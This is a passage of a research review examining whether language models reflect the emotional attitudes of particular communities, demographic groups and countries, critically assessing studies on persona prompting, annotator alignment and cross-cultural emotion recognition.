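The easiest way to test whether a model picks up a community's attitudes is to train a finished model a little further on that community's posts. *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models* (2023) did this with six online communities. The resulting models differed in how negative or toxic their text about various groups was, which is good evidence that a community's attitudes can enter a model. But all six models had the same earlier training, and programs scored their text, so any bias in those programs affected the comparison.

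Training models from scratch makes it easier to isolate the effect of the text they learn from. *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024) compares versions of BERT, a small model by current standards, trained on either Wikipedia or general web text. The two sources contain different gender associations. For example, masculine pronouns are unusually common next to "teacher" in Wikipedia, while feminine pronouns are in the web text. However, the sources also differ in subject and style, so a difference between the models may not come from who wrote the text.

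*Pythia* (2023) describes a more controlled experiment. Its developers went back to a point late in training and repeated the rest with the same text in the same order, but swapped gendered pronouns. Measured gender bias fell. This shows that word patterns in training text can change a model's associations, though the experiment tested pronouns rather than any group's feelings.

Training a model only on old text changes the authors it learns from. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", one of them continued with a hostile stereotype of the period, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. This is a single sample from a leading prompt. A neutral opening about news from Warsaw produced an ordinary birth notice.

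The talkie project has the most promising pair of models for large-scale work. One has 13 billion parameters and learned from English text published before 1931. The other, talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, has the same design and learned from the same amount of modern web text. A researcher could ask both how pleasant "divorce" or "foreigner" is and attribute most of the difference in their answers to the text. Some later text seems to have slipped into the pre-1931 collection, though, since Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) note in *A Language Model from 1913* that the model trained on it could name the US president of 1936. Even without that later text, the model would only partly represent the people of 1930, because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns, such a model depends on what people wrote down and what archives preserved and scanned.

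Experiments like these are rare for large models because each version needs its own expensive training run. Most of the evidence about the models people use every day is therefore indirect, such as a match between their training text and what they write.

### Why a match with published ratings can mislead

Close agreement between a new model's ratings and a well-known word list doesn't prove that the model feels about words as people do, or even that it answers as they would, because there are two other possible explanations for the agreement.

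The model's training data may have included the word ratings. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports that models had memorised well-known psychological questionnaires, and that larger models tended to memorise them better. Word ratings are just as easy to download. Memorisation can't fully explain the scores, since GloVe reached .73 for valence using word counts, which can't reproduce a table of ratings. But it could raise a large model's score by an unknown amount.

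The model's emotional associations may also resemble those of the people who did the rating. In a hypothetical population made up of two equally large groups, one group rates a word 7 and the other rates it 3, so the population's average is 5. If 90% of a list's raters come from the first group, the list's average is 6.6. A model that rates the word 6.6 matches the list exactly, but its rating is 1.6 points above the population's average and 3.6 points above the second group's.

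A high correlation over thousands of words would hardly reveal this. If the ratings had no noise, a model that exactly copied the valence ratings of the men in Warriner and colleagues' study would still correlate at about .94 with the women's, which most researchers would call excellent agreement.

A better test would use new, unpublished ratings from groups large enough to average separately, and would concentrate on the words where those groups disagree. It would also have to include older people, who are mostly missing from the existing English lists, because a model could match one of those lists exactly and still predict poorly how a 75-year-old feels about "retirement".

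## Models compared with groups inside the United States

Several studies have compared models with groups of people, mostly Americans, using whole texts rather than single words. The researchers give a model a task without naming any group, then measure how closely its answers match each group's. This closeness is the model's default alignment with that group.

### Tweets about COVID-19 and abortion

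He, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*, applied this idea to emotions. They had 36 language models, all now outdated, write tweets on topics such as mask mandates and abortion rights. They compared the models' tweets with real tweets by liberals and conservatives, using the political slant of the news outlets people shared to tell the two groups apart. They scored all the tweets for 11 emotions with SpanEmo, the classifier that often mislabeled AAVE as angry in the study by Dorn and colleagues.

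The researchers defined alignment as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between two distributions of emotions. If p and q are the shares of an emotion in the two sets of tweets, and m is the average of p and q, then:

distance² = ½ × sum of p × log₂(p ÷ m) + ½ × sum of q × log₂(q ÷ m)

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no emotion in common. In an invented example with two emotions, liberals' tweets are 60% anger and 40% joy, conservatives' are 70% anger and 30% joy, and a model's are 20% anger and 80% joy. The average of the model's and the liberals' shares is 40% anger and 60% joy. The squared distance between the model and liberals is about 0.125, so the distance is 0.35 and the alignment is 0.65. The same calculation gives an alignment of 0.56 between the model and conservatives, and 0.91 between liberals and conservatives.

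On COVID-19, nearly all the models were further from both liberals and conservatives than the two groups were from each other, and all of them were closer to liberals than to conservatives. On abortion, the models were again far from both groups but didn't lean significantly towards either. He and colleagues suggest that much of the models' training text about COVID-19 came from social media, where liberals dominate, while people on both sides have written about abortion for decades.

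The liberal lean may have a simpler explanation. In the invented example, the model has no political leaning, but its tweets are cheerful, which puts them closer to liberals' less angry tweets. He and colleagues found much less anger and disgust, and much more optimism, in tweets that GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 model wrote about mask mandates than in people's tweets. If liberals were the less angry group on COVID-19, cheerfulness alone could have produced the lean.

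Models may also differ from both groups because they write for a different reason. People usually tweet about mask mandates because they feel strongly about them, while a model writes because someone asked it to. Liberals and conservatives share that strong feeling, which brings them closer to each other than to any model.

SpanEmo was trained to recognise emotions using tweets labelled by crowdworkers, so the study compares the emotions those crowdworkers might have seen in tweets by models and partisans. He et al. argue that the classifier's mistakes matter less because the same classifier scored every tweet, but that is true only if it makes the same mistakes on all of them. If one side swears or uses sarcasm more, the classifier could misjudge that side more often.

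The researchers also told the models to write as a liberal or a conservative. On COVID-19, these instructions brought eight of the 12 models trained to follow instructions closer to the group they were imitating. Asking for a conservative view also brought the models closer to liberals, perhaps because it added some of the anger and disgust missing from their tweets. The models' liberal lean hardly changed. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found a similar contrast in posts by AI agents, where conservative posts expressed more anger and disgust and liberal ones more joy.

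Newer evidence suggests that political personas reflect some real differences between liberal and conservative writing. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) examines how eight models' internal representations of words change when they adopt a liberal or conservative persona, including where the words fall between good and bad. The differences between the two personas correlated at .64 on average with the differences between two simple word-vector models, one trained on liberal text and one on conservative text. So a model may have learned much about how each side uses words even if its default tweets resemble neither side's.

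### Whose ratings models match by default

Most later tests treat models as annotators. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 1,500 texts for offensiveness and 3,717 for politeness, on five-point scales. The texts came from POPQUORN, a dataset that records each human rater's background. Neither task involves rating emotion, though both concern how people react to a text.

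The models' offensiveness ratings were about 0.2 points further from Black raters' than from White raters', and their politeness ratings about 0.15 points further. Gender made no significant difference. On offensiveness, the distance also grew by 0.01 points for each year of a rater's age. This adds up to about 0.4 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old, twice the difference between Black and White raters. But all the traits together explained little of the variation in distance, so a rater's background predicts poorly how closely a model will match that person.

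In September 2026, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open models on offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. They recorded the probability that a model gave to each of the five possible ratings, and compared these probabilities with the shares of a group's raters who chose each one:

score = 1 − (average number of steps the ratings must move to match ÷ 4)

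The researchers tested base models, which have only learned to predict text, and instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Both generally matched White raters better than Black raters, by an average of 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models. A gap of 0.089 is equivalent to moving about 36% of the ratings by one extra step. The gaps between men and women were below 0.01. The models also matched college-educated raters best overall, but on offensiveness, nine of the 12 instruction-tuned models were closest to people with no education beyond high school.

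This doesn't independently confirm the earlier study, because the offensiveness and politeness ratings come from the same dataset. The size of the racial gap is also unreliable, because some groups had fewer raters per text. Suppose half of a group would rate a comment 2 and the other half 3, and a model also splits its probability equally between 2 and 3. With hundreds of raters, the model scores a perfect 1. With one rater, who has to pick 2 or 3, half of the model's probability is one step from the rating, so the model scores 0.875. A model can therefore score 0.125 lower for a group with one rater per text, even if it matches that group exactly.

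Occhipinti and colleagues checked for this by keeping one randomly chosen rater from each group for each text. Much of the racial gap disappeared for base models, and for a few it reversed. The gap also shrank for instruction-tuned models, but every one of them still matched White raters better. These models put most of their probability on a single rating, which makes their scores less sensitive to the number of raters. If a model put all its probability on one rating, the number of raters wouldn't affect its average score.

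There is fairly good evidence that instruction-tuned models match White raters best on these tasks, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The evidence is stronger than in *NLPositionality*, where noise could explain the whole difference between Black and White participants. But the stronger evidence still doesn't show that the models read sadness or joy as White Americans do.

### Asking a model to answer as someone else

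Persona prompting means telling a model to answer as a person of a stated background. If the researcher changes only the description of the person, any systematic change in the model's answers must come from that description. But the answers could change without becoming more like those of real people of that background, so the researcher also needs ratings from them.

An experiment also needs a control, because almost any extra words can change a model's answer. Schäfer and colleagues used placebo prompts that gave a height, a star sign, a house number and a favourite colour. Describing a rater's real background changed GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings by 0.19 points on average, and some placebo prompts changed them by more. The researchers still consider the effects of demographic details more systematic. But the size of a change is not evidence that a model can predict how a group would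 answer.

Occhipinti and colleagues compared each persona's answers with those of the people it was supposed to represent. On average, base models moved closer to every group. Instruction-tuned models hardly changed overall, because they moved closer to men and White raters but further from women, Asian raters and, above all, Black raters. The harm was greatest for offensiveness ratings, which the table gives on a scale from 0 to 1.

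| Persona | Group's average rating compared with all raters' | Change in instruction-tuned models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| White | −.018 | −.026 |
| Black | +.052 | +.080 |
| Asian | −.003 | +.010 |
| Man | +.006 | −.004 |
| Woman | +.003 | +.039 |

Women found the comments about as offensive as others did, but telling a model to answer as a woman raised its offensiveness ratings. The models' ratings seem to reflect a stereotype that women are easily offended.

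The Black persona moved the ratings in the right direction, but .028 too far. The instruction-tuned models' match with Black raters fell by 0.074, and for the persona of a Black woman it fell by 0.087. The models had apparently rated the comments as too offensive to begin with, so raising the ratings took them further from people's. The overshoot alone wouldn't normally make the match worse, since a model that started at the overall average would have gone from .052 away from Black raters to .028 away. On politeness, the models had started too low, so raising the ratings often improved the match even when it didn't reflect the group's views.

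The wording of the persona also mattered. When the researchers presented it as an interview in which the model introduced itself, instruction-tuned models moved further from all 16 groups on average, including White raters. The persona therefore worsened the match with Black raters under both wordings but improved the match with White raters under only one.

Larger models matched people better overall but were no better at adjusting to a persona. The researchers suspect that instruction tuning caused the harm, because it appeared in the tuned versions of models whose base versions had improved. This inference is reasonable, but instruction tuning combines written examples, human preferences and company rules, and the comparison doesn't show which was responsible.

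### Why a fuller description can reduce agreement

*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, July 2026) tested whether models imitate a person better when given more information about them. It gave five open models every combination of the attributes recorded in five datasets. Three of the tasks concerned toxicity, politeness and offensiveness. The other two concerned feelings. One was to rate the sentiment of a text, and the other was to name the emotion in a personal story.

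The stories came from ISEAR, a survey in which people in 37 countries described situations that had made them feel anger, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, sadness or shame. So these results aren't specific to Americans.

Agreement with people was usually highest when the prompt gave one to three of the rater's attributes, and never highest when it gave all of them. On toxicity, for example, Mistral's agreement (kappa) rose from .276 to .323 when the prompt gave the rater's politics and LGBTQ status. On emotion, age was the most useful attribute, raising accuracy by 12.9 percentage points for Mistral and 3.8 for Qwen. But every persona made Gemma and DeepSeek less accurate.

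It is puzzling that Mistral did better when the prompt included the writer's age. The survey asked people about all seven emotions, so age should be little help in identifying which one a story describes. The longer prompt may have helped for some reason unrelated to age. Replacing the age with an irrelevant detail, such as a house number, would have tested this.

Chance also affects the comparison between short and long descriptions, because Kamruzzaman and colleagues compared the best result for each number of attributes. There are 35 ways to choose three of the seven attributes but only one way to use all seven, so the best result for three will tend to be better by luck. But there are also 35 ways to choose four, so luck alone would not make three attributes do better than four. The fact that results peaked at one to three attributes therefore suggests that extra details do make them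 somewhat worse.

The researchers' explanation is that some attributes divide people into groups that react to words in opposite ways. They trained a simple classifier to estimate how each word affected each group's ratings. On sentiment, the weights for women and men correlated at −.633, and including gender in prompts helped little. They argue that no single persona can satisfy both groups. But a prompt that describes a woman needs to match only women. If women and men react in opposite ways, gender should be especially useful to a model that has learned how they differ. The result makes more sense if the models haven't learned this, or have learned a false stereotype.

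Attributes may also affect a model differently in combination. Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, gave four models 315 personas that combined age, gender and culture, and asked them to name the emotion in stories from ISEAR. They converted each answer into intensities using an NRC lexicon, so crowdworkers' associations were part of the measurement. Llama 3 inferred slightly less anger when "male" was used on its own (−.005), but slightly more when it was combined with other attributes (+.003). For "female", the change was +.007 on its own and −.006 in combination. These changes are tiny and could be noise, but they give no reason to expect the effects of separate attributes to simply add together.

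Malik and colleagues also used the size of these changes to find which personas' answers were closest to those a model gives without a persona. Answers for under-18 and gender-queer personas were often among the furthest away. These distances don't show which people the model matches. If the word "man" barely changes an answer, the model may be answering like a man by default, or it may be ignoring the word.

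### Angry men and sad women

Personas have also brought out gender stereotypes about emotion. In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) gave five models, including GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2, more than 7,500 events from ISEAR. They asked each model what it would feel as a man and as a woman in the same event. Across all the models, anger appeared 13,173 times in answers given as a man and 7,042 times in answers given as a woman. Sadness appeared 6,886 times for men and 10,635 times for women.

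The researchers then checked the answers of one Llama 2 model against the emotions people had reported.

| Persona and emotion | Share of the model's answers that were right | Share of reported cases it found |
|---|---|---|
| Man, anger | .51 | .93 |
| Woman, anger | .81 | .49 |
| Man, sadness | .85 | .88 |
| Woman, sadness | .46 | .98 |

When it answered as a woman, the model missed about half of the anger that people had reported, and more than half of its "sadness" answers were wrong. One woman had reported feeling angry after a serious argument with someone dear to her. For that event, a smaller Llama 2 model gave "sadness" when answering as a woman and "anger" when answering as a man.

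Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the models reflect stereotypes rather than men's and women's actual experiences. The survey can't show how often men and women get angry in daily life, because it asked people for examples of each emotion. But it does show that applying the stereotype to particular events gives many wrong answers. An app that used such a model to respond to users' problems might comfort an angry woman as if she were sad.

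Newer models show much less gender bias when asked about someone else's emotions. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 descriptions of people in photographs, swapped the genders, and had six models choose from 26 emotions. Only four of the 155 comparisons they could make were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly eight expected by chance. None of the four involved anger or sadness, and GPT-5 mini showed no significant differences.

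This may mean that models have improved, or that asking a model to be a woman brings out stereotypes that describing a woman doesn't. Herbert and colleagues also compared only each emotion's total count. If changing the gender added anger to one description and removed it from another, the total would stay the same.

Models can also show stereotypes when they answer as someone of a particular race or religion, or as someone with a disability. For *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write 20 scenarios for each of 135 emotion words. Llama 3.1 405B then named the emotion in each scenario as a member of a given group, for example by completing a sentence that began "As a woman, I think". When answering as an Asian person, it often gave "shame" for scenarios about anger, fear or sadness. It often gave "guilt" when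 answering as a Hindu, and "frustration" for 26.5% of all the emotions when answering as a physically disabled person.

The researchers also found lower accuracy for Black, female, low-income and less educated personas, and the lowest for a persona that was Black, female and low-income. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the emotion GPT-4o was supposed to write about. A lower score for the Black persona therefore means that the model more often gave an answer the researchers counted as wrong when asked to answer as a Black person, which doesn't show that it understands Black people's feelings less well.

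Okawa and colleagues also gave some of the scenarios to 60 people and found similar patterns. Black participants, like the Black personas, were more likely to read fear as anger, and women were more likely than men to read anger as fear. Some of what looks like stereotyping could therefore reflect real differences. But only 16 participants were Black, and two were Asian. Participants had to choose from six emotions that didn't include shame, guilt or frustration, so the study couldn't test the most striking stereotypes.

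### Why a match doesn't reveal the source

A model can match White raters best without having learned from White people, simply by learning the overall average. White raters supplied about three-quarters of the offensiveness ratings that Schäfer and colleagues used, so the average was bound to be close to theirs. In similar data from Occhipinti and colleagues, White raters' mean rating was .018 below the overall average and Black raters' was .052 above it. A model that always gave the overall average would be nearly three times as far from Black raters' mean as from White raters', regardless of who wrote its training text.

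A model can also match a group because of a general habit, as the cheerful model in the invented example matched liberals. Or the match can come from a trait that the researchers didn't measure. If a model had learned from city dwellers, and most of the White raters in a study lived in cities, the model would appear to match White people.

The age group a model matches best can also change during training. Base models were generally closest to the oldest raters, while most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest. Pretraining text can't explain this change, since the researchers compared the same models before and after tuning. Young people may have supplied the feedback used in tuning, or the developers may have told annotators of all ages to apply standards that young people share.

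Personas are also a problem because a model can learn about a group from people outside it. Llama's association between Asian people and shame could come from Asian Americans' own accounts, from novels and films by outsiders, or from psychology textbooks that contrast "shame cultures" with "guilt cultures". If it came mostly from outsiders, collecting more text of the same kind would strengthen the stereotype without adding anything about how Asian Americans feel.

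## Models compared with people in different countries

A chatbot that learned mostly from American text may describe how it feels to turn down a neighbour's food in a way that suits people in Chicago better than people in Tokyo, even when it answers in Japanese. In *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023) looked for this problem in English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, and concluded that multilingual models mostly reflect Western norms. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, but later studies still cite this conclusion.

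### Emotion words and answers in four languages

The researchers first put 271 emotion words into sentences such as "I feel joy", machine-translated the sentences, and measured the distances between the emotions' word vectors in a model. They then correlated these distances with those in other languages and models. The correlation is high if, for example, "joy" is close to "elation" and far from "anger" in both sets of vectors.

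| Language | Match with English, separate models | Match with English, one multilingual model | Match between the language's own model and the multilingual one |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | – | .758 |
| Spanish | .222 | .628 | .318 |
| Chinese | .213 | .437 | .378 |
| Japanese | .055 | .485 | .332 |

The separate models were versions of RoBERTa, each trained on one language, and the multilingual model was XLM-RoBERTa. Emotions in the other languages were arranged much more like the English ones in the multilingual model than in the separate models, while the English arrangement changed least. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that training on many languages together ties emotion words to their English counterparts.

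That is plausible, but the separate models learned from different text, so their low correlations don't measure cultural difference alone. The same is true of the embeddings that Sikora and colleagues compared. Comparing two separately built Japanese models would have shown how much disagreement to expect within one language. Translation also removed some distinctions, since the 271 English emotions became only 210 distinct expressions in Chinese.

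Psychologists have documented that Americans express pride more openly and Japanese people accept shame more readily. The researchers next looked for this difference in the models. The word vectors gave inconclusive results. The researchers also measured how likely GPT-3 was to continue six scenarios, such as winning an award in front of coworkers, with "I feel proud" or "I feel ashamed" in each language, and found no consistent pattern.

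Finally, they put 19 questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about how they would feel in everyday situations. They either wrote in English and named a country ("You live in China") or translated the question and left the country out. Two volunteers per language rated how closely each answer matched what they would expect from a native speaker. English answers were rated highest, and Chinese and Japanese answers were rated lower when the question was in those languages than when it was in English. The researchers compare GPT-4 to an American who speaks fluent Japanese but doesn't know the culture.

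Nobody checked whether Americans would have given those answers, though, and an answer that is wrong for Japan isn't necessarily American. In the paper's main example, GPT-4's answer in English was that someone living in Japan would feel nervous about confronting a friend at the friend's home. Its answer in Japanese was that this would be fun and exciting. But the Japanese question used the word *taiketsu*, which suggests a showdown or a match, so the answer may have been a sensible one to a question about playing a game.

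### The same 400 events in six countries

A stronger test needs people in several countries to judge the same events. For *CULEMO*, Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) collected 400 questions, such as how you would feel if you didn't tip a waiter. At least five native speakers in each of six countries (the United States, Mexico, Germany, the United Arab Emirates, Ethiopia and India) chose joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral, and the majority answer became that country's label. For an arranged marriage without your input, the label was anger in the United States and the Emirates but neutral in the other four countries.

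Agreement between two countries' labels was highest for Ethiopia and the Emirates and for Germany and the Emirates, at 55% of the events. Germany and India agreed least, at 29%. People would probably agree more about everyday events, because the researchers had looked for events that people in different cultures would react to differently.

Even the 55% agreement between Germany and the Emirates could come mostly from how common the neutral label was. It was used for 87% of events in Germany and 58% in the Emirates, so if the two sets of labels were unrelated, both would still be neutral for about half the events (0.87 × 0.58 = 0.50). The German annotators may have felt little about these events, or they may have been less willing to name a feeling about an imagined event.

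The researchers then asked 11 models the questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched a country's labels when the prompt named the country. The first figure in each cell is for English prompts and the second is for prompts in the local language.

| Country | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Ministral 8B | Always answering "neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60 | 57 | 56 | 65 | 51 |
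| Mexico | 64 / 65 | 58 / 61 | 62 / 64 | 57 / 32 | not stated |
| Germany | 51 / 50 | 46 / 42 | 46 / 48 | 58 / 72 | 87 |
| UAE | 55 / 48 | 48 / 54 | 56 / 56 | 61 / 6 | 58 |
| Ethiopia | 54 / 29 | 51 / 49 | 51 / 51 | 49 / 23 | not stated |
| India | 40 / 40 | 40 / 36 | 41 / 41 | 39 / 19 | not stated |

Belay and colleagues conclude that the models represent the United States, Mexico and Germany better than the other three countries. The result for Germany depends heavily on the neutral labels. Ministral had the best score for Germany, 72%, but a program that always answered "neutral" would have scored 87%. The three commercial models in the table matched Mexicans better than Americans, and with English prompts they matched Ethiopians better than Germans.

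India had the lowest scores. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to choose only between positive, negative and neutral, its accuracy with Hindi prompts rose from 40% to 62%. Many of its earlier mistakes were therefore probably confusions between negative emotions, such as choosing anger where Indians had chosen guilt.

Changing the language of the prompt affected some models much more than others. GPT-4 matched 54% of the Ethiopian labels when asked in English but only 29% when asked in Amharic, while Claude and Gemini hardly changed. Ministral matched 6% in Arabic, well below the 17% expected from random guessing among six options, so it must often have failed at the task itself. These drops show how well a model handles a language, so they aren't evidence of whose feelings it has learned.

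Naming the country in an English prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy by at most six percentage points. The paper describes a 21-point gain for GPT-4 in Hindi, but its tables show accuracy of 40% with the country named and 41% without.

The effect may be small partly because GPT-4 often gave the same answer for every country. In the published examples, it predicted guilt about not tipping and anger about the arranged marriage in all six countries, which matched the American labels. Its default answer didn't always match the American label, though. It also predicted anger in every country about an insult to someone's religion, although the American label was neutral.

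### How strongly people show closeness, pride, guilt and anger

A model can choose a suitable emotion and still misjudge how strongly people would show it. Psychologists call emotions such as closeness, friendly feelings, guilt and shame socially engaging because they connect people. Socially disengaging emotions, such as pride, self-esteem, anger and frustration, set a person apart from others.

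*Emotionally expressive interdependence in Latin America* (Salvador, Idrovo Carlier and colleagues, 2024) compared how strongly people express these emotions. In the first study, 198 European Americans, 197 Mexicans and 203 Chileans imagined doing well or badly on an exam, or hearing good or bad news about friends or family. They rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express each emotion when discussing the event with people close to them.

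For *Expressing Social Emotions* (April 2026), Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues gave this survey to six models. They told each model to answer as a European American in English, and as a Mexican and a Chilean in Spanish. Each model answered 48 questions 190 times per persona, for a total of 164,160 answers. The models were DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Phi 4, Mistral 7B, Qwen 3 32B and a small OpenAI model that the paper calls both 4o-mini and o4-mini.

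One table in the paper lists anger as engaging and guilt as disengaging. This looks like a slip, because under the paper's own definitions anger is disengaging and guilt is engaging. *Cultural Differences in Emotion Suppression in Belgian and Japanese Couples* classifies both emotions in line with those definitions, and Salvador and colleagues also class guilt as engaging.

| Pattern in people | Models that matched | Models that showed the opposite | No significant difference |
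|---|---|---|---|
| Latin Americans express engaging emotions more than disengaging ones | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| European Americans express disengaging emotions more than engaging ones | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Among positive emotions, people express engaging ones more | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| That gap is larger for Latin Americans | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Among negative emotions, people express disengaging ones more | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| That gap is larger for European Americans | 2 | 1 | 3 |
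| Latin Americans are more expressive overall | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| People express positive emotions more than negative ones | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Every model got the pattern for European Americans backwards, although they are probably the best represented of these groups in the training text. European Americans' overall preference for disengaging emotions appears only when positive and negative emotions are combined. Over the four situations, they expressed positive engaging emotions, such as closeness, more than positive disengaging ones, such as pride, as Latin Americans did. They put pride and self-esteem first only after a personal success.

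A model can get the separate comparisons right and the combined one wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that Americans rate closeness 4.0, pride 3.8, guilt 2.0 and anger 2.6. Engaging emotions (closeness and guilt) average 3.0, and disengaging ones (pride and anger) average 3.2. A model's ratings are 4.8, 3.8, 2.0 and 2.4, so it also puts closeness above pride and anger above guilt. But its engaging emotions average 3.4 and its disengaging ones 3.1, which reverses the overall result. The actual models did something similar, because they rated closeness and friendly feelings very high.

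After a personal success, most models playing a European American rated pride and self-esteem above closeness and friendly feelings. Gemini and Qwen did the opposite.

The models' answers also depended on the form of the question. When the models had to choose between two emotions, Gemini playing a European American picked the engaging one only 45% of the time, so it no longer contradicted the human results. GPT and DeepSeek picked it about 55% of the time and Qwen 69%. When asked which of two people would show an emotion more strongly, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek chose the Latin American in 74% to 86% of cases. These models apparently associated Latin Americans with being more expressive to some extent, but their answers didn't reflect this when they played one. Mistral and Qwen had matched people on this point in the ratings, but here they chose the European American 86% and 98% of the time.

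### English prompts for Mexican and Chilean personas

Asking the Mexican and Chilean personas in English improved every model's overall match with the human patterns, though DeepSeek and Mistral did worse on one comparison. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest the models encode more knowledge of Latin American culture in English than in Spanish.

A simpler explanation may be that the model uses rating scales differently in Spanish. In the main experiment, the European American persona answered in English and the Latin American ones in Spanish, so such a difference would look like a difference between cultures. Using English for every persona removes this problem, so the match could improve even if the model draws on no more information about Mexico in English.

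The English and Spanish words also differ in meaning. For "ashamed", the Spanish prompt used *vergüenza*, which can mean either shame or embarrassment. The English prompt avoids this ambiguity, but it gives the model a different question from the one Mexicans answered.

### Narrow answers

People in the survey disagreed with one another far more than the models' repeated answers did. The researchers measured this with the effective number of ratings in use, where p is the share of answers at each point of the scale:

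effective number = e^(−sum of p × ln p)

The number is 6 if answers are spread evenly over all six points, and about 1.6 if a model answers 5 in 80% of cases and 6 in the rest. People averaged 4.94 in the United States and 5.26 in both Mexico and Chile. The models averaged 2.79 for the American persona, 3.30 for the Mexican and 3.23 for the Chilean.

A model's narrow range of answers is a problem if a researcher treats 190 of them as if they came from 190 Americans. It isn't a problem in every use, since one person asked the same question 190 times would also give similar answers. Low variation also makes tiny differences statistically significant. If a model rates closeness 4 and pride 3 almost every time, the difference will be significant, but this shows only that the model is consistent.

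Raising the models' temperature, a setting that makes their answers more random, didn't fix the mismatch with people. For most models, the spread of answers barely changed. Qwen's answers as an American became much more varied, but its overall match with people got worse.

### The writer's country and the reader's

The researchers supplied the situations in these surveys, but real users describe their own, and a model may understand accounts from some countries better than those from others. Turdubaeva and Lee tested this in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (March 2026), using 350 events from each of 15 countries in the ISEAR survey. They asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, to answer as a person from each of the 15 countries and say what that person would feel in each event, which gave 472,500 answers.

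The writer's country affected accuracy much more than the persona's country did. GPT-4o's average accuracy ranged from 62% to 80% across writers' countries but only from 72% to 75% across personas.

| Writer's country | GPT-4o, average of all 15 personas | GPT-4o, persona from the writer's country |
|---|---|---|
| Malawi | 80% | 80% |
| Austria | 80% | 81% |
| Honduras | 79% | 78% |
| India | 78% | 79% |
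| United States | 73% | 72% |
| Sweden | 69% | 70% |
| Zambia | 69% | 68% |
| China | 62% | 67% |

Giving GPT-4o a persona from the writer's country didn't improve its accuracy overall. Averaged over the 15 countries, accuracy was about 74% both with that persona and across all personas. China was the main exception, with a gain of five percentage points, or about 17 of the 350 events.

GPT-4o recognised the feelings of Malawian, Honduran and Indian writers better than those of Americans, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it interprets everyone as a Westerner would. But the accounts from some countries may have been clearer. All the texts were in English, many of them translated, and most of the writers were students several decades ago.

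Some Chinese accounts were also very short. One person reported anger at South Korea winning more gold medals than China, and another reported disgust at girls dressed like Americans. For both accounts, the prediction was joy under every persona. Human readers in another country might well make the same mistakes, but the study did not test any.

The scoring can also mark correct answers wrong when the persona is from another country. The prompt asked what a Finn, for example, would feel in that situation, but the researchers counted an answer as correct only if it matched what the writer had felt. If a Finn wouldn't be angry about China's medals, a model that predicts no anger has answered the question correctly.

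### Emotional tone in Russian

A developer's country might also affect how a model talks about places and people. In *REGARD* (July 2026), Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues asked 19 models in Russian for their opinion of 500 people, places, events and groups from 12 post-Soviet countries. Two other models, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.6 35B, rated the valence, arousal and dominance of each answer from 0 to 1.

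The models differed more in arousal than in valence. Average arousal ranged from .34 for Russia's YandexGPT to .58 for GLM-4.7, and valence from .61 to .76. On the 1988 Spitak earthquake in Armenia, YandexGPT wrote calmly about the importance of earthquake safety, while Google's Gemma 4 described immense suffering and a wound that hadn't healed.

When the researchers grouped the models by tone and by how often they gave generic answers, the groups did not follow country of origin. The four Russian models fell into three groups, with YandexGPT among the evasive models and GigaChat and T-pro among the expressive ones. Two sizes of Qwen 2.5, from the same Chinese developer, were also in different groups. Models that gave more generic answers tended to have lower arousal (a correlation of −.81), but the evasive group still had lower arousal after the researchers removed those answers.

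Chetvergov and colleagues think that later training on how to handle requests for opinions explains the differences between models better than national origin does. The result fits that explanation, but they didn't vary the training to test it. Some models may also write more calmly because their Russian is weaker. The differences shrank when the prompt asked for a description instead of an opinion.

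To check the judges, 15 people rated 300 of the answers, three people per answer. The judges' average scores correlated with people's at .845 for valence, .565 for arousal and .513 for dominance. The arousal correlation is better than it looks, because people agreed only weakly with one another on arousal (.284, where 1 is perfect). By the formula used earlier for group averages, the mean of three such ratings has a reliability of about .54, so even perfect judges would correlate with that mean at only about .74 (√.54).

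The judges could still be wrong about individual answers. They gave one text about Uzbeks in Kazakhstan a valence of .90, apparently because it was diplomatic, while people saw mixed feelings and gave it .43. The study also compared the models only with one another, so it can't show whether any of them sounds like people in Russia, Armenia or the United States.

### Do models feel like Westerners?

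A model can handle English better than Amharic without reacting to events as an American would. There is good evidence that models are more skilled in some languages than others, particularly GPT-4's much lower accuracy when asked in Amharic. The low ratings for Chinese and Japanese answers in 2023 are further evidence. Training text that is mostly in English would explain these results well.

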